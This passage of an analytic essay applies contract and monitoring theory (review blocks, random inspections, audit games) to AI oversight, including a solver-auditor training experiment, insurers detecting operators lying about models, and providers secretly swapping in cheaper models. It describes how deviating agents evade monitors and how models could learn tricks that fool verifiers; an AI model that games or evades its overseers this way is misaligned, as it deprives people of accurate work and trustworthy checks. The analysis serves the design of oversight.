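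Such a test has to treat disguised jobs the same as openly deviating ones, which is difficult if the owner doesn't know what the disguise looks like. Her pass-or-fail records won't help, because a successfully disguised job looks like any other pass. She would have to take apart some of the jobs that passed and see how the contractor did them.

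## Repeated relationships in which penalties destroy value

A fine, even a wrongful one, moves money from the contractor to the owner, but many penalties have no recipient. If no court would enforce a fine, the owner may only be able to stop giving the contractor work for a while. He then loses income and she goes without the jobs he would have done, so a wrongful suspension leaves both worse off. A medical board that suspends a competent doctor, or a company that cuts off a software agent's access to its tools, also gives something up.

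### Price wars without any cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel. The firms agree to restrict output and keep the price high, although each would earn more by secretly producing extra. They can't see each other's output, but they can see the market price, which tends to fall both when a firm cheats and when demand is weak. Because they all sell the same product at the same price, they can't punish one firm without punishing the rest.

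The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then start restricting output again. A firm that produces a little extra earns more now but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the extra profit equals the increase in the probability of a war times the profit the firm would lose in one.

No firm cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm can work that out, so they know that a low price means only that demand was weak. They start the price war anyway, because if they forgave low prices on the grounds that nobody had cheated, producing extra would carry no risk and the agreement would collapse. Once the war has begun, no firm can gain by restricting its output alone, but the firms would all gain by ending the war together. They therefore face the same temptation to renegotiate as a principal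 who has threatened a severe penalty.

Green and Porter argued that a sharp fall in prices followed by a recovery can be part of how a stable cartel works. Economists had usually read such episodes as a sign of a cartel breaking down or of established firms fighting off a newcomer. Green and Porter's example was American rail freight in the 1880s. If each week of cooperation carried a 2.5% chance of starting a price war and each war lasted ten weeks, figures close to Porter's estimates for that cartel, the railways would spend a fifth of their time in price wars. Green and Porter called the evidence presumptive and accepted that few industries fit the model's assumptions.

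### The loss per period

Suppose the contractor does one job a month for a fixed fee, and the owner suspends him after a fail. The suspension must cost him at least 14.29 in future income, the same minimum as the fine. A compliant contractor fails one job in five, so he loses 2.86 per month on average.

Let g be the gain from deviating, and let p and q be the probabilities of a fail after compliance and after deviation. The smallest penalty that works is g / (q − p), and a compliant agent bears it with probability p. With ℓ = q / p, his expected loss per period is

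p × g / (q − p) = g / (ℓ − 1)

In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) derived this loss for partners who can punish each other only by ceasing to cooperate. For the contractor, ℓ is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 and the loss is 10 / 3.5 = 2.86. A compliant agent's expected penalty in a one-off contract has the same formula, but there the owner keeps the money and can return it through a higher wage, whereas here it is lost. More patience doesn't reduce the loss, because a contractor who cares more about the future can be deterred by a shorter suspension, but he must still expect to lose 14.29 from it.

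J therefore determines how large the penalty must be, and ℓ determines how much value it destroys. Suspensions reverse the earlier ranking of two monitors with a J of 0.7. An owner who paid bonuses and couldn't collect fines preferred the stricter monitor (a = 0, b = 0.3). With suspensions, that monitor destroys 4.29 of value a month, while the lenient one (a = 0.3, b = 0) destroys none because it never fails a compliant job.

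The figure of 2.86 includes only the contractor's loss. Suppose a compliant job is worth 30 to the owner, both sides discount the future equally, and neither can find another partner during a suspension. Each then loses the same fraction of the relationship's value to them.

| Monthly fee | Contractor's income above his cost | Share of value lost | Combined loss per month | Owner's average gain |
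|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 57% | 11.43 | 6.43 |
| 17.50 | 7.50 | 38% | 7.62 | 7.74 |
| 20 | 10 | 29% | 5.71 | 7.14 |
| 25 | 15 | 19% | 3.81 | 4.05 |

A contractor who earns only a little above his cost has little to lose, so the owner must suspend him for a long time. If he values next month's income at 90% of this month's, the suspension must last 13 months at a fee of 15 but only four at 17.50. The owner therefore gains by paying more than she needs to attract him, which economists call paying an efficiency wage. Green and Porter similarly find that the most profitable cartel gives up some profit in normal times to have fewer or shorter price wars.

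### Judging several jobs together

The owner can reduce the loss by waiting for stronger evidence. Suppose she reviews two jobs at a time and suspends the contractor only if both fail. If he complies on both jobs, both fail with probability 0.04. If he deviates on one, the probability is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which is still 4.5 times as high. A compliant contractor's expected loss is therefore still 2.86, but he bears it once per pair of jobs instead of once per job. With n jobs in a block and a penalty only if all fail, the loss per job is 2.86 / n, ignoring the cost of delay.

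| Jobs per block | Chance that a complier fails them all | Penalty needed | Loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14.29 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 4% | 71 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 357 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1,786 | 0.71 |

The owner must keep the results to herself until the block ends, because a contractor who knew that his first job had passed could safely deviate on the second.

Longer blocks also need larger penalties, which may exceed the relationship's whole future value, the most the owner can take away. Suppose the contractor earns 10 a month above his cost and values next month's income at 90% of this month's. Reviewing each job separately works, but reviewing jobs in pairs does not, even if two fails end the relationship for good, because deviating on the first job saves him 10 and the threat is worth only 9.69 to him. If he values next month's income at 95% of this month's, reviewing pairs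 works and roughly halves the loss, but blocks of three are too long.

Abreu and colleagues separated the effects of patience and timing. When partners can see each other's actions perfectly, lower interest rates, shorter periods between decisions and faster reports all have the same effect. With noisy signals, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier. Shorter periods and faster reports make it harder if the interest rate is already low, because the partners have to respond to less evidence at a time.

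Roy Radner's review strategies, developed in the 1980s, use long review periods and milder penalties. The principal adds up the agent's results over each period and punishes him only if the total is clearly worse than compliance would produce. A compliant contractor fails 20 of 100 jobs on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If the owner suspends him only for 35 or more failures, she wrongly suspends him in fewer than one review in 1,000.

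This leaves the contractor some room to cheat. Each deviation adds 0.7 fails on average, so he could deviate on about 21 jobs before his expected total reached 35. But random variation in the total grows only with the square root of the number of jobs. In a review of 10,000 jobs, the same margin of 3.75 standard deviations is 150 fails, or about 214 deviations. He could then deviate on only about 2% of the jobs instead of 21%. A patient principal can therefore get close to full compliance with few wrongful penalties. The rule that punishes only a block of straight fails deters even a single deviation, but it needs a far larger penalty.

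### How long to watch before acting

*Designing Incentive Schemes Based on Intervention* (Park and van der Schaar, 2010) calculates the best length of a review when the penalty hurts everyone. In its example, five users share a communication channel for 100 time slots, and a message gets through only if nobody else transmits in the same slot. The group does best if each user transmits in 20% of slots, but a user who switches to 80% gets four times as many messages through. A device listens for the first few slots, records whether each was idle or busy, and can then jam the channel for the rest of the period.

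When someone transmits too often, fewer slots are idle. The best rule is to jam the channel completely if the number of idle slots is below a threshold, partially if it is exactly at the threshold, and not at all if it is above. This punishment destroys the least value because the lowest idle counts are the strongest evidence of a deviation.

A device that listens for only one slot has too little evidence for any rule to work, and one that listens for 21 or more has too little time left to punish. Even a device that always caught the deviator and jammed every later slot would fail if it listened for more than 25 slots, because by then the deviator would have sent more than a cooperative user sends in all 100. Listening for 18 slots is best. The users then get 0.37 messages through per slot in total, compared with 0.41 if they all cooperated without any jamming and less than 0.01 if they all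 transmitted 80% of the time.

Liu applies review blocks to an AI agent in an appendix to *Blackwell Boundaries*. The agent can follow a protocol or deviate for a gain of g. The principal reviews n tasks together and restricts the agent's access, at a cost to it of L, if any task produces a warning signal. One kind of deviation avoids the warning on a given task with probability 3/5, and Liu's condition for deterring it is

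g ≤ δⁿ [1 − (3/5)ⁿ] L

Here δ is the value of a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. More tasks make a warning more likely but delay the restriction. By this condition, if δ is 0.9, the largest gain the rule deters rises from 0.36L with one task to 0.57L with three, then falls.

The condition omits false fails, and in this example the result does not hold once they are included. Under Liu's probabilities, an honest agent produces the warning on 50% of tasks and this deviator on 40%. (The appendix calls its other signal the warning, but the formula fits this one.) Honesty therefore makes a restriction more likely, so no value of L can deter the deviation. The bracket should contain the deviator's probability of restriction minus the honest agent's.

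A second kind of deviation produces the warning on 73% of tasks, so the rule can deter it, but longer blocks make the rule worse. The difference between a deviator's probability of restriction and an honest agent's falls from 0.23 with one task to 0.18 with two and 0.11 with three, because honest agents become more likely to produce at least one warning. A longer block helps only if the rule for combining the results separates honest agents from deviators better than a single task does.

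### Rare bad news

In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2022) studies a principal who both designs the monitor and decides when to dismiss the agent. The wage is fixed, the agent chooses at every moment whether to work, and more precise monitoring costs more. If the principal wants continuous effort, she does best with a monitor that occasionally produces strong evidence of shirking. She dismisses the agent as soon as such evidence arrives and otherwise keeps him.

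Weaker signals would accumulate and show the agent how close he was to dismissal, so he could adjust his effort accordingly. The principal prevents this by combining weak evidence into a single strong signal. Wong contrasts this with the partnerships studied by Abreu and colleagues, in which the partners must respond to whatever signals they get and so do worse when signals arrive more often.

The longer the agent stays in the job, the more he has to lose from dismissal. The bad news becomes more precise, and it becomes rarer so fast that some agents never lose their jobs. This fits evidence that workers who have been in a job longer are less likely to leave it. However, economists also explain that pattern by workers' search for better jobs and by what workers and firms learn about each other, so it doesn't show that employers monitor in this way.

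### When more information does harm

In Wong's model, the principal commits to her plan in advance and the agent sees the same signals she does. Zhu (2018), in *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?*, drops both assumptions and finds that extra information can then make the principal worse off. He distinguishes a signal's "incentive power", which corresponds to J, from its "statistical power", which corresponds to ℓ.

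Zhu's principal sees evidence of the agent's effort that she can't prove to anyone. She would never admit to good news that obliged her to pay a bonus, so the best contract pays a fixed salary and uses the threat of dismissal. The contract also leaves her equally well off whether she passes or fails the agent, so she reports in whatever way gets the most effort from him today. That means failing him on any evidence of low effort, however weak. In the terms used here, she maximises J even when this lowers ℓ.

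Suppose the contractor's workshop has an alarm that goes off on 1% of compliant jobs and 31% of deviating ones. Alone, the alarm has a J of 0.30 and an ℓ of 31, and penalties cost the contractor 0.33 a month. The owner then adds an inspector who, independently of the alarm, fails 40% of compliant jobs and 90% of deviating ones. If she can commit to punishing only when both signs indicate deviation, the loss falls to 0.15. If she can't, she fails the job on either sign. J then rises to 0.525, but ℓ falls to 2.3 and the loss rises to 7.73. A contractor who earns 5 a month above his cost would comply under the alarm alone if he were patient enough, but not under both monitors when the owner can't commit.

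In Zhu's model, the principal and agent foresee this and agree on a contract that makes dismissal after a fail less likely. If the added information is weak enough, they reduce the probability of dismissal to zero, and the agent makes no effort. In his main example, the principal starts with rare bad news and adds a continuously fluctuating measure of performance, which looks slightly bad about half the time.

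The result depends on how much self-restraint we can expect from the principal. Zhu notes that better information never hurts in standard models where both sides see the signals, or in several earlier models where only the principal sees them. He reaches a different conclusion from those earlier private-information models because he rules out equilibria in which the principal keeps to a reporting rule she would rather abandon. A principal avoids the problem if she can let a fixed public rule decide, or if she never collects the weak signal.

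### Noisy games in the laboratory

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people cooperate when they can't be sure what their partner intended. At Harvard, 384 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player could pay 2 points to give the other between 3 and 8. After each round, the pair continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's final move but not whether the computer had changed it.

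In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, when the benefit was 3 points, no equilibrium supported cooperation among players who cared only about their own points, and participants cooperated 32% of the time. With larger benefits, cooperative equilibria existed and participants cooperated 49–61% of the time. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, records one successful replication of the study, from 2016.

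A small amount of noise did not visibly reduce cooperation. With the benefit at 8 points, cooperation was 78% without errors, 82% with an error rate of 1/16 and 59% with an error rate of 1/8. At the lower error rate, a partner who intends to defect is 15 times as likely to be seen defecting as one who intends to cooperate, but at the higher rate only seven times as likely.

Players also waited for more evidence before they punished. In the noisy games with cooperative equilibria, they cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in games without errors. Many punished only after two or three defections, and these lenient strategies were among the successful ones. Waiting for two defections works like a review block of two rounds, except that players saw each result immediately. A partner could therefore exploit the leniency by defecting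 every other round.

These results support the theory's advice about strong evidence better than they support its exact predictions. Fudenberg and colleagues found that players used a wide variety of strategies in every treatment, and that many always defected even where this earned little. They concluded that the players hadn't fully learned how others behaved. The game also differs from a suspension that benefits nobody, because a player who punishes by defecting saves 2 points.

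Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, gave both players the same noisy public signal, as in Green and Porter's cartel. Payoffs fell as the noise increased. Payoffs were below the theoretical maximum when noise was low but above it when noise was high. The strategy that best fitted the players' choices compared the latest signal with a single threshold, much like a trigger price.

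*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) reports a later experiment that kept the game's payoffs fixed and compared perfect information, a noisy public signal and noisy private signals. Players sustained cooperation in all three treatments. Under noise, they used more lenient and more complex strategies, which reduced the harm from the noise.

In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested how reaction speed affects collusion. Participants chose how much to produce in a market with noisy prices, and the researchers varied how long they had to wait before changing their output. Fast reactions should help collusion by shortening the time in which a cheat can profit, but they also lead players to punish on less evidence. With noisy prices, being able to react quickly no longer helped players collude.

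## Occasional inspection and the inspector's own incentives

The owner who suspends her contractor after a fail still pays for an inspection of every job. Suppose she goes back to fines and inspects only a share r of jobs, which she picks at random so that the contractor can't tell in advance which they will be. A compliant contractor then fails with probability 0.2r and a deviating one with probability 0.9r, so the smallest fine that makes compliance worthwhile is

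c / (rJ)

If she halves the number of inspections, the fine must double from 14.29 to 28.57. If she inspects one job in ten, it must be 142.86. A compliant contractor expects to lose 2.86 per job at every inspection rate, because wrongful fines become proportionally rarer as they grow. Saving money by inspecting less often is therefore easier on compliant contractors than hiring a weaker inspector. In the earlier example, halving the chance of catching a deviator nearly tripled the fine, because the inspector still failed just as many compliant jobs.

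If the contractor were risk-neutral and fines were unlimited, the owner could spend almost nothing on inspections by setting very large fines, much as larger punishments can replace detection in Becker's model. A cap on fines creates a minimum inspection rate, which is 24% of jobs if the largest fine is 60.

The contractor's risk aversion also gives the owner a reason to keep inspecting. As in the earlier sections, the contractor's satisfaction from pay w is 10√w. Each inspection costs 3. The table shows the owner's cheapest pay schedule at four inspection rates.

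| Jobs inspected | Pay if not inspected | Pay after a pass | Pay after a fail | Average pay | Average pay plus inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 27.94 | 14.88 | 25.33 | 28.33 |
| One in two | 25.00 | 31.04 | 7.37 | 25.65 | 27.15 |
| One in three | 25.00 | 34.31 | 2.47 | 25.98 | 26.98 |
| One in four | 25.00 | 37.73 | 0.18 | 26.31 | 27.06 |

As inspections become rarer, the contractor faces a larger gamble and needs more pay to accept it. The owner does best to inspect about one job in three. If an inspection cost only 1, she would inspect about 57% of jobs.

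All of this depends on the contractor not knowing which jobs she will inspect. In the United States, many monitors of particle pollution take a reading only once every six days, on a calendar that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. Eric Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to compare days with and without readings, and found dirtier air on the days without. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped time the reductions. On a day when everyone knows the monitor is off, the chance of detection is zero, so no fine for a bad reading can change behaviour. The agency could remove this opportunity by taking the same number of readings on random days.

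### Rare bonuses and withheld pay

A principal who can't collect fines could promise a very large bonus for passing a rare random inspection. Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2024), in *Contracts with Inspections*, point out that she could get nearly the whole value of the relationship by inspecting with a tiny probability and paying only when she finds the agent doing the agreed action. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, prove that such a problem usually has no best contract, because the principal can always inspect a little less and promise a little more. Like Mirrlees's severe penalties, the scheme needs payments that few principals could make and a gamble that few agents would accept.

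Ezra and colleagues therefore require the principal to pay unless an inspection catches the agent. In the contractor's case, she would pay a wage w for every job except those that fail inspection. The most he can lose is the wage, so w must be at least 14.29 / r. If she inspects every job, she pays 14.29 for each pass, or 11.43 per job on average. If she inspects half of them, she pays 28.57 for 90% of jobs, or 25.71 per job on average. If an inspection costs less than 14.29, the extra pay from inspecting fewer jobs exceeds what she saves on inspections, so she does best to inspect every job.

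Occasional inspection works better if the outcome also provides evidence. In an example from Ezra and colleagues, with their amounts multiplied by 100, a success is worth 100 to the principal. Good work costs the agent 35 and always succeeds, middling work costs 10 and succeeds half the time, and idling costs nothing and succeeds one time in ten. The principal can pay 10 to check, without error, whether the agent did good work. He gets a bonus after a success unless a check finds that he didn't.

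| Chance of a check | Bonus | What the principal keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| One in three | 37.50 | 59.17 |
| Certain | 35 | 55 |

An agent who shirks usually fails and loses the bonus even without a check, so the check has to provide only part of the deterrent. The paper's random scheme, with a bonus of 35 and a check three times in seven, doesn't quite work because the agent would earn 2 on average by idling and nothing by working well.

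Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, study a similar exchange for companies that can skip a costly safety precaution. Skipping it causes visible harm with probability h, and an inspector checks for it with probability β. The company loses its expected pay T in either case, so it takes a precaution costing κ only if

[1 − (1 − β)(1 − h)] T ≥ κ

Suppose the precaution costs 6 and harm follows 5% of the time when the company skips it. With no inspection, pay would have to be at least 120 for the risk of losing it to justify the precaution. If pay is 60, the principal must inspect 5.3% of the time, and if pay is 40, she must inspect 10.5% of the time.

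Fallah and Jordan consider only contracts that pay a fixed share of output. They find that when inspection becomes more expensive, the principal inspects less and pays more. When the precaution becomes more expensive, she also pays more, but she may inspect more or less often, because a better-paid company has more to lose. In their case study, a principal has a limited number of inspectors, and the companies differ only in how much they cost to inspect. She concentrates on those that cost less to inspect and may never inspect many of the others. A company could therefore raise its own pay by making itself hard to inspect. The principal can discourage this only by refusing to treat the inspection cost as fixed.

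### Penalties for false reports

Sometimes the agent tells the principal what kind of agent he is, and she checks a few of the reports. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) considers an operator who tells an insurer which language model he will run. The insurer charges more for an unreliable model, so the operator may claim to run a reliable one. In Chen's example, the AI agent will issue $1,000 of customer refunds, for which the insurer charges $500 if the model is reliable and $700 if it isn't. The operator gains $200 by lying. The insurer detects the lie 30% of the time by comparing the model's behaviour with a reliable model's, so the smallest penalty that deters the lie is $200 / 0.3 = $666.67.

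Several types of operator might make the same false claim. If type θ gains Δ(θ) from it and the insurer detects that type with probability q(θ), the smallest sufficient penalty for the claim is the largest ratio:

max Δ(θ) / q(θ)

The penalty needed to deter a false claim is the gain from it divided by the chance of detection, so the operator with the most to gain is not always the hardest to deter. An operator who would gain $1,000 and faces an 80% chance of detection needs a penalty of $1,250, while one who would gain $200 and faces a 10% chance needs $2,000. If a better check raised the second operator's chance of detection to 20%, a $1,000 penalty would deter him, and the penalty needed to deter both would fall to $1,250. An insurer with a fixed budget for checking should therefore start with the false claim that has the highest ratio of gain to chance of detection. No finite penalty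 deters a profitable lie that the insurer has no chance of detecting.

Chen assumes that the check never flags an honest report. If it did so 5% of the time, only the difference between the chances of flagging a lie and flagging an honest report would count, as with J. The second operator would then need a penalty of $200 / 0.05 = $4,000, twice as much as before, and an honest operator would expect to lose $200 to false flags. The first operator's penalty would rise only from $1,250 to $1,333, because false flags matter less for lies that the check catches more often.

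An operator can also avoid charges if his model's actions never reach the insurer's meter. Chen reports that one model, Kimi-K2.5, produced invalid commands about 36% of the time in a test of 25 runs. A contract that treats an invalid command as a safe outcome charges nothing for it, which can make an unreliable model look attractive. Chen proposes a fee for each invalid command. But the operator has an incentive to prefer an unreliable model only when the average charge exceeds the value of a successful action plus the cost of a failed one, and he would then do even better by switching the agent off.

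*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies audits of many claimants at once. Its motivating case is an American benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The principal pays each claim, chooses what share of each kind to audit, and fines anyone she catches lying.

In one example by Das and colleagues, half the claimants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and the fine for falsely claiming 2 is 4. If the principal audits a share p of the larger claims, a liar expects 2 − 4p. Telling the truth brings him 1, so she needs p above 1/4 to deter lying. At exactly 1/4 he is indifferent, and Das and colleagues assume that he then does whatever is worst for her. This reverses the usual convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. Her worst-case payoff per claimant is 0.25 when p is exactly 1/4 and almost 1.875 when p is just above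 it. No audit rate is therefore exactly optimal, but she can get as close to 1.875 as she likes by setting p slightly above 1/4.

If the fine doubles to 8, an audit rate just above 1/8 gives the same incentives. Das and colleagues prove that a larger fine can never hurt the principal or reduce total welfare, because she can lower the audit rate in proportion and spend less on audits. In their simulations, audit rates fell as penalties rose. In some simulated cases, she does best to tolerate some lies. If nearly everyone is entitled to the highest payment, for instance, giving it to the few who aren't costs less than auditing everybody else.

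The audits in this model make no mistakes, and Das and colleagues leave noisy audits for future work. Errors would weaken the case for large fines because, as shown earlier, a risk-averse contractor needs more compensation for a rare, severe wrongful penalty than for a frequent, mild one with the same expected loss.

### Buying a detailed evaluation only after some signals

A principal can do better than inspecting at random if a cheap signal helps her decide when to inspect. In the earlier example, the owner considered hiring a second inspector and paying the bonus only if both passed the job, which cut her expected payout by 1.27. A fail from the first inspector already rules out the bonus, so she can send the second only after a pass. That happens on 80% of compliant jobs, so a second inspection is now worth buying at up to 1.59 instead of 1.27. Under the lenient rule, which pays if either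 inspector passes the job, she needs the second inspection only after a fail, which happens on 20% of compliant jobs.

Saig and colleagues study such contracts for companies that buy text or code from an AI provider. The buyer can't see which model produced an answer, so the provider can secretly use a cheaper one. Under an adaptive contract, the buyer announces in advance which coarse signals will lead her to pay for a detailed evaluation, and how much she will pay the provider in each case. The best contract is easy to compute if there are few models to choose from, or if the coarse and detailed evaluations are independent and the buyer wants the most expensive model. In general, computing even an approximately best contract is intractable.

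The question-answering test used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with evaluated answers. The provider could choose between GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. The coarse signal was whether the answer had more than 250 characters, which cost nothing to check. In the detailed evaluation, a person compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o Mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, so a short answer was some evidence that the provider had used the more expensive model.

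Under the best adaptive contract, the buyer paid $0.03 for a long answer without evaluating it further. She sent short answers for comparison and paid $0.47 for each one that won. Saig and colleagues calculated that the provider would then use GPT-4o and the buyer would gain an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best non-adaptive contract. The gain depends on their assumption that a winning answer was worth $2 to her. They also assumed that the provider could change only the model. A real provider could also disguise a cheap model by telling it to write shorter answers, and the effect would depend on how often those answers won the comparison.

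For code, Saig and colleagues used SWE-bench, in which a model tries to fix reported software bugs and a set of tests checks the result. They took the average success rates of six OpenAI models and treated each test as an independent draw. The buyer ran two tests first and could then pay for eight more. She wanted to get the provider to use GPT-5, the best of the six.

The best policy depended on the price of a test. When tests were cheap, she ran the extra ones only after both initial tests had passed. At higher prices she ran them only after both had failed, and at the highest prices she never ran them. A good model fails both tests less often than it passes both, so checking only the failures costs less. An extra check is useful only if some result of it leads to payment, so checking failures also gives an unlucky provider a second chance to earn something. When Saig and colleagues varied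 the number of tests, three initial tests and 17 extra ones worked best for these data.

The independence assumption matters more for code than the result suggests, because a model that misunderstands a bug is likely to fail several tests together. Saig and colleagues found that simple policies remained best when they added correlation. This supports using a simple contract, but a buyer would still have to estimate the correlation to set the payments.

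### When the inspector decides whether to look

So far, the principal has announced an inspection rate and kept to it, but outsiders may find this hard to verify. If the threat of inspection makes everyone comply, each inspection costs money and finds nothing, so she is tempted to skip it. Saig and colleagues show that a principal who can't commit will inspect at random only if she is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

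Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this idea to two language models in training. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to send each answer for a more thorough check. They call an answer "misaligned" if it looks good but is wrong or careless. The solver gets some gain g from such answers, since ordinary training can reward persuasive mistakes. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely.

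Let D be the solver's reward gap, the difference between its reward for an answer that escapes or survives an audit and its reward for one that an audit finds misaligned. If the auditor checks with probability q, misalignment costs the solver qD on average. The solver is indifferent when

q = g / D

The auditor earns R for catching a misaligned answer, pays k for every audit, and pays a further f when it audits an aligned answer, which is the false-alarm cost. If the solver's answers are aligned with probability p, an audit is worth (1 − p)R − pf − k. The auditor is indifferent when

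p = (R − k) / (R + f)

When 0 < g < D and R > k, no other pair of rates is an equilibrium. If all answers were aligned, the auditor would stop checking. The solver would then produce misaligned answers, which would make auditing worthwhile again.

If the catch reward is 1, the audit cost is 0.2 and the false-alarm cost is 0.6, half the answers are aligned, since 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5. If the gain from misalignment is 0.2 and the reward gap is 1, the auditor checks 20% of answers.

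| Solver's reward gap | Auditor's catch reward | Audit rate | Aligned answers | Misaligned answers nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 69% | 25% |

Doubling the solver's reward gap halves the audit rate and leaves alignment at 50%. If the auditor kept checking 20% of answers, the larger gap would make misaligned answers worse for the solver than aligned ones. But as answers improved, the auditor would find too few bad ones to justify checking so often, and it would check less until misalignment was worthwhile again. The larger gap therefore reduces auditing, but a larger share of misaligned answers goes undetected.

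Alignment depends instead on the auditor's rewards. Doubling the catch reward raises alignment to 69%, while halving the audit cost raises it only to 56%. Reaching 90% would require a catch reward of 7.4. The reward gap still determines how much auditing is needed to keep the solver indifferent.

This is consistent with Das and colleagues' model, in which larger fines help the principal, because their principal commits to her audit rate. If the principal here could hold the auditor to a rate just above 20%, the solver would do best to answer well every time. Audits would then catch nothing and cost the auditor 0.8 each, or about 0.16 per answer, so the principal would have to reward the auditor for checking as well as for finding bad answers.

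The equilibrium is a poor predictor of how two models would behave in training. Agarwal and colleagues note that it is generally not stable, so small departures from it may not die out. Models that adjust gradually may instead cycle, with stretches of good answers followed by less auditing and then more bad answers. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards during training to keep the models close to a state with good answers and little auditing.

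### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues tested this proposal on programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a small open-weight model. The solver either wrote a program or abstained. The auditor saw any program the solver wrote and either raised no objection or wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail. Separate benchmark tests determined whether the program was correct.

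They scored each outcome by its value to the principal: 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a wrong one that the auditor caught, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program that the auditor missed. The models trained on one of eight reward profiles, which a controller chose at the start of each round, rather than on these values directly. The solver trained under that profile while the auditor stayed fixed, and then the auditor trained while the solver stayed fixed. The controller measured the resulting value on problems outside the training set and used it to choose the next profile by Thompson sampling, which favoured profiles that had done well recently but kept trying those whose value was less certain.

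The three main comparisons each ran for 80 rounds. In two of them, the solver and auditor trained together under fixed rewards. One used a simple reward for correctness, and the other used the default profile from which the controller's options had been built. In the third, the solver trained alone for the same total number of optimisation steps.

Agarwal and colleagues call an incorrect program a hallucination if the solver submitted it instead of abstaining. The table gives hallucinations as a share of all responses to 200 problems outside the training set, with eight responses per problem.

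| Training | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default profile | 59.8% |
| Fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The adaptive rate is 52% lower than the rate with the fixed default profile, the best comparison. On 400 further problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, the rate was 56.75% with adaptive rewards, 32% lower than the 84% with the fixed reward for correctness.

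A solver can lower this rate by abstaining more, and can bring it to zero by never answering. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone with a positive reward for abstaining, it abstained almost every time. But a larger share of the programs the adaptive solver submitted were correct than in any of the comparisons, so it had become more selective, not just more likely to abstain.

It still abstained too often on LiveCodeBench. Hallucinations fell, but it also solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained with the fixed reward for correctness, which is a drawback for a user who needs working code. It was worth less to the principal than the untrained model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a change in difficulty, since a willingness to abstain that suits one set of problems may not suit another. They suggest recalibrating the rewards on the new problems.

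The experiment had only one training run per method, so the reported margins of error reflect variation between problems but not between training runs. The comparison with the default profile also doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing rewards during training and how much from finding a better profile, which might have worked just as well if held fixed. Training several times with each of the eight profiles held fixed would separate the two effects.

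The results also do not test the prediction that a larger penalty for the solver reduces auditing. Testing it would require raising the penalty while holding the auditor's rewards fixed, and measuring how often the auditor objected. Programming is also an unusually easy setting for such a study, because the benchmark tests check both models almost independently. If another language model gave the final verdict, its errors would affect the rewards of both the solver and the auditor.

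## Correcting a reward for known error rates

Agarwal and colleagues used benchmark tests to judge the programs in their experiment, but many models train on the verdicts of less reliable verifiers. A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can adjust the rewards for a pass and a fail to account for them, much as the owner did when she set the contractor's payments.

A language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. In policy-gradient training, the model samples an answer, a verifier scores it, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the answer more likely after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one. REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, makes an average update of

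E[R × G]

where R is the reward and G is the gradient of the logarithm of the answer's probability, the direction in which a change to the parameters raises that probability fastest. G averages zero over the answers the model samples. This is because the probabilities must add up to 1, so making some answers more likely makes others less likely.

### How a trained model differs from a contractor

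The contractor knew his payment schedule and chose the action with the highest expected payoff. Policy-gradient training doesn't require a model to know the schedule or compare payoffs, and it changes the model only through answers the model has sampled. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight contains a solution less than 1% of the time. The other groups contain no solution to reinforce, however large the reward. Similarly, training can't reinforce a trick that fools the verifier until the model samples it.

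A model can't turn down the job, so training has no participation constraint. The level of pay determined whether the contractor would accept the work, but in training only the differences between rewards affect the average update. For example, if the developer adds 5 to every reward, the average update stays the same because 5 × G averages zero. Rewards are just numbers, so the developer needs no budget and can make them as negative as she likes.

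Compliance cost the contractor 10, but a model loses no reward by solving a problem carefully unless the developer adds a penalty to the training objective, such as one for long answers. Without such a penalty, any positive gap, however small, pushes the model towards correct answers on average as long as J is positive, though a smaller J weakens the push.

### The backward correction

Let R be the true reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let r be the verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Correct answers pass with probability 1 − b and incorrect ones with probability a, so the average verdict is

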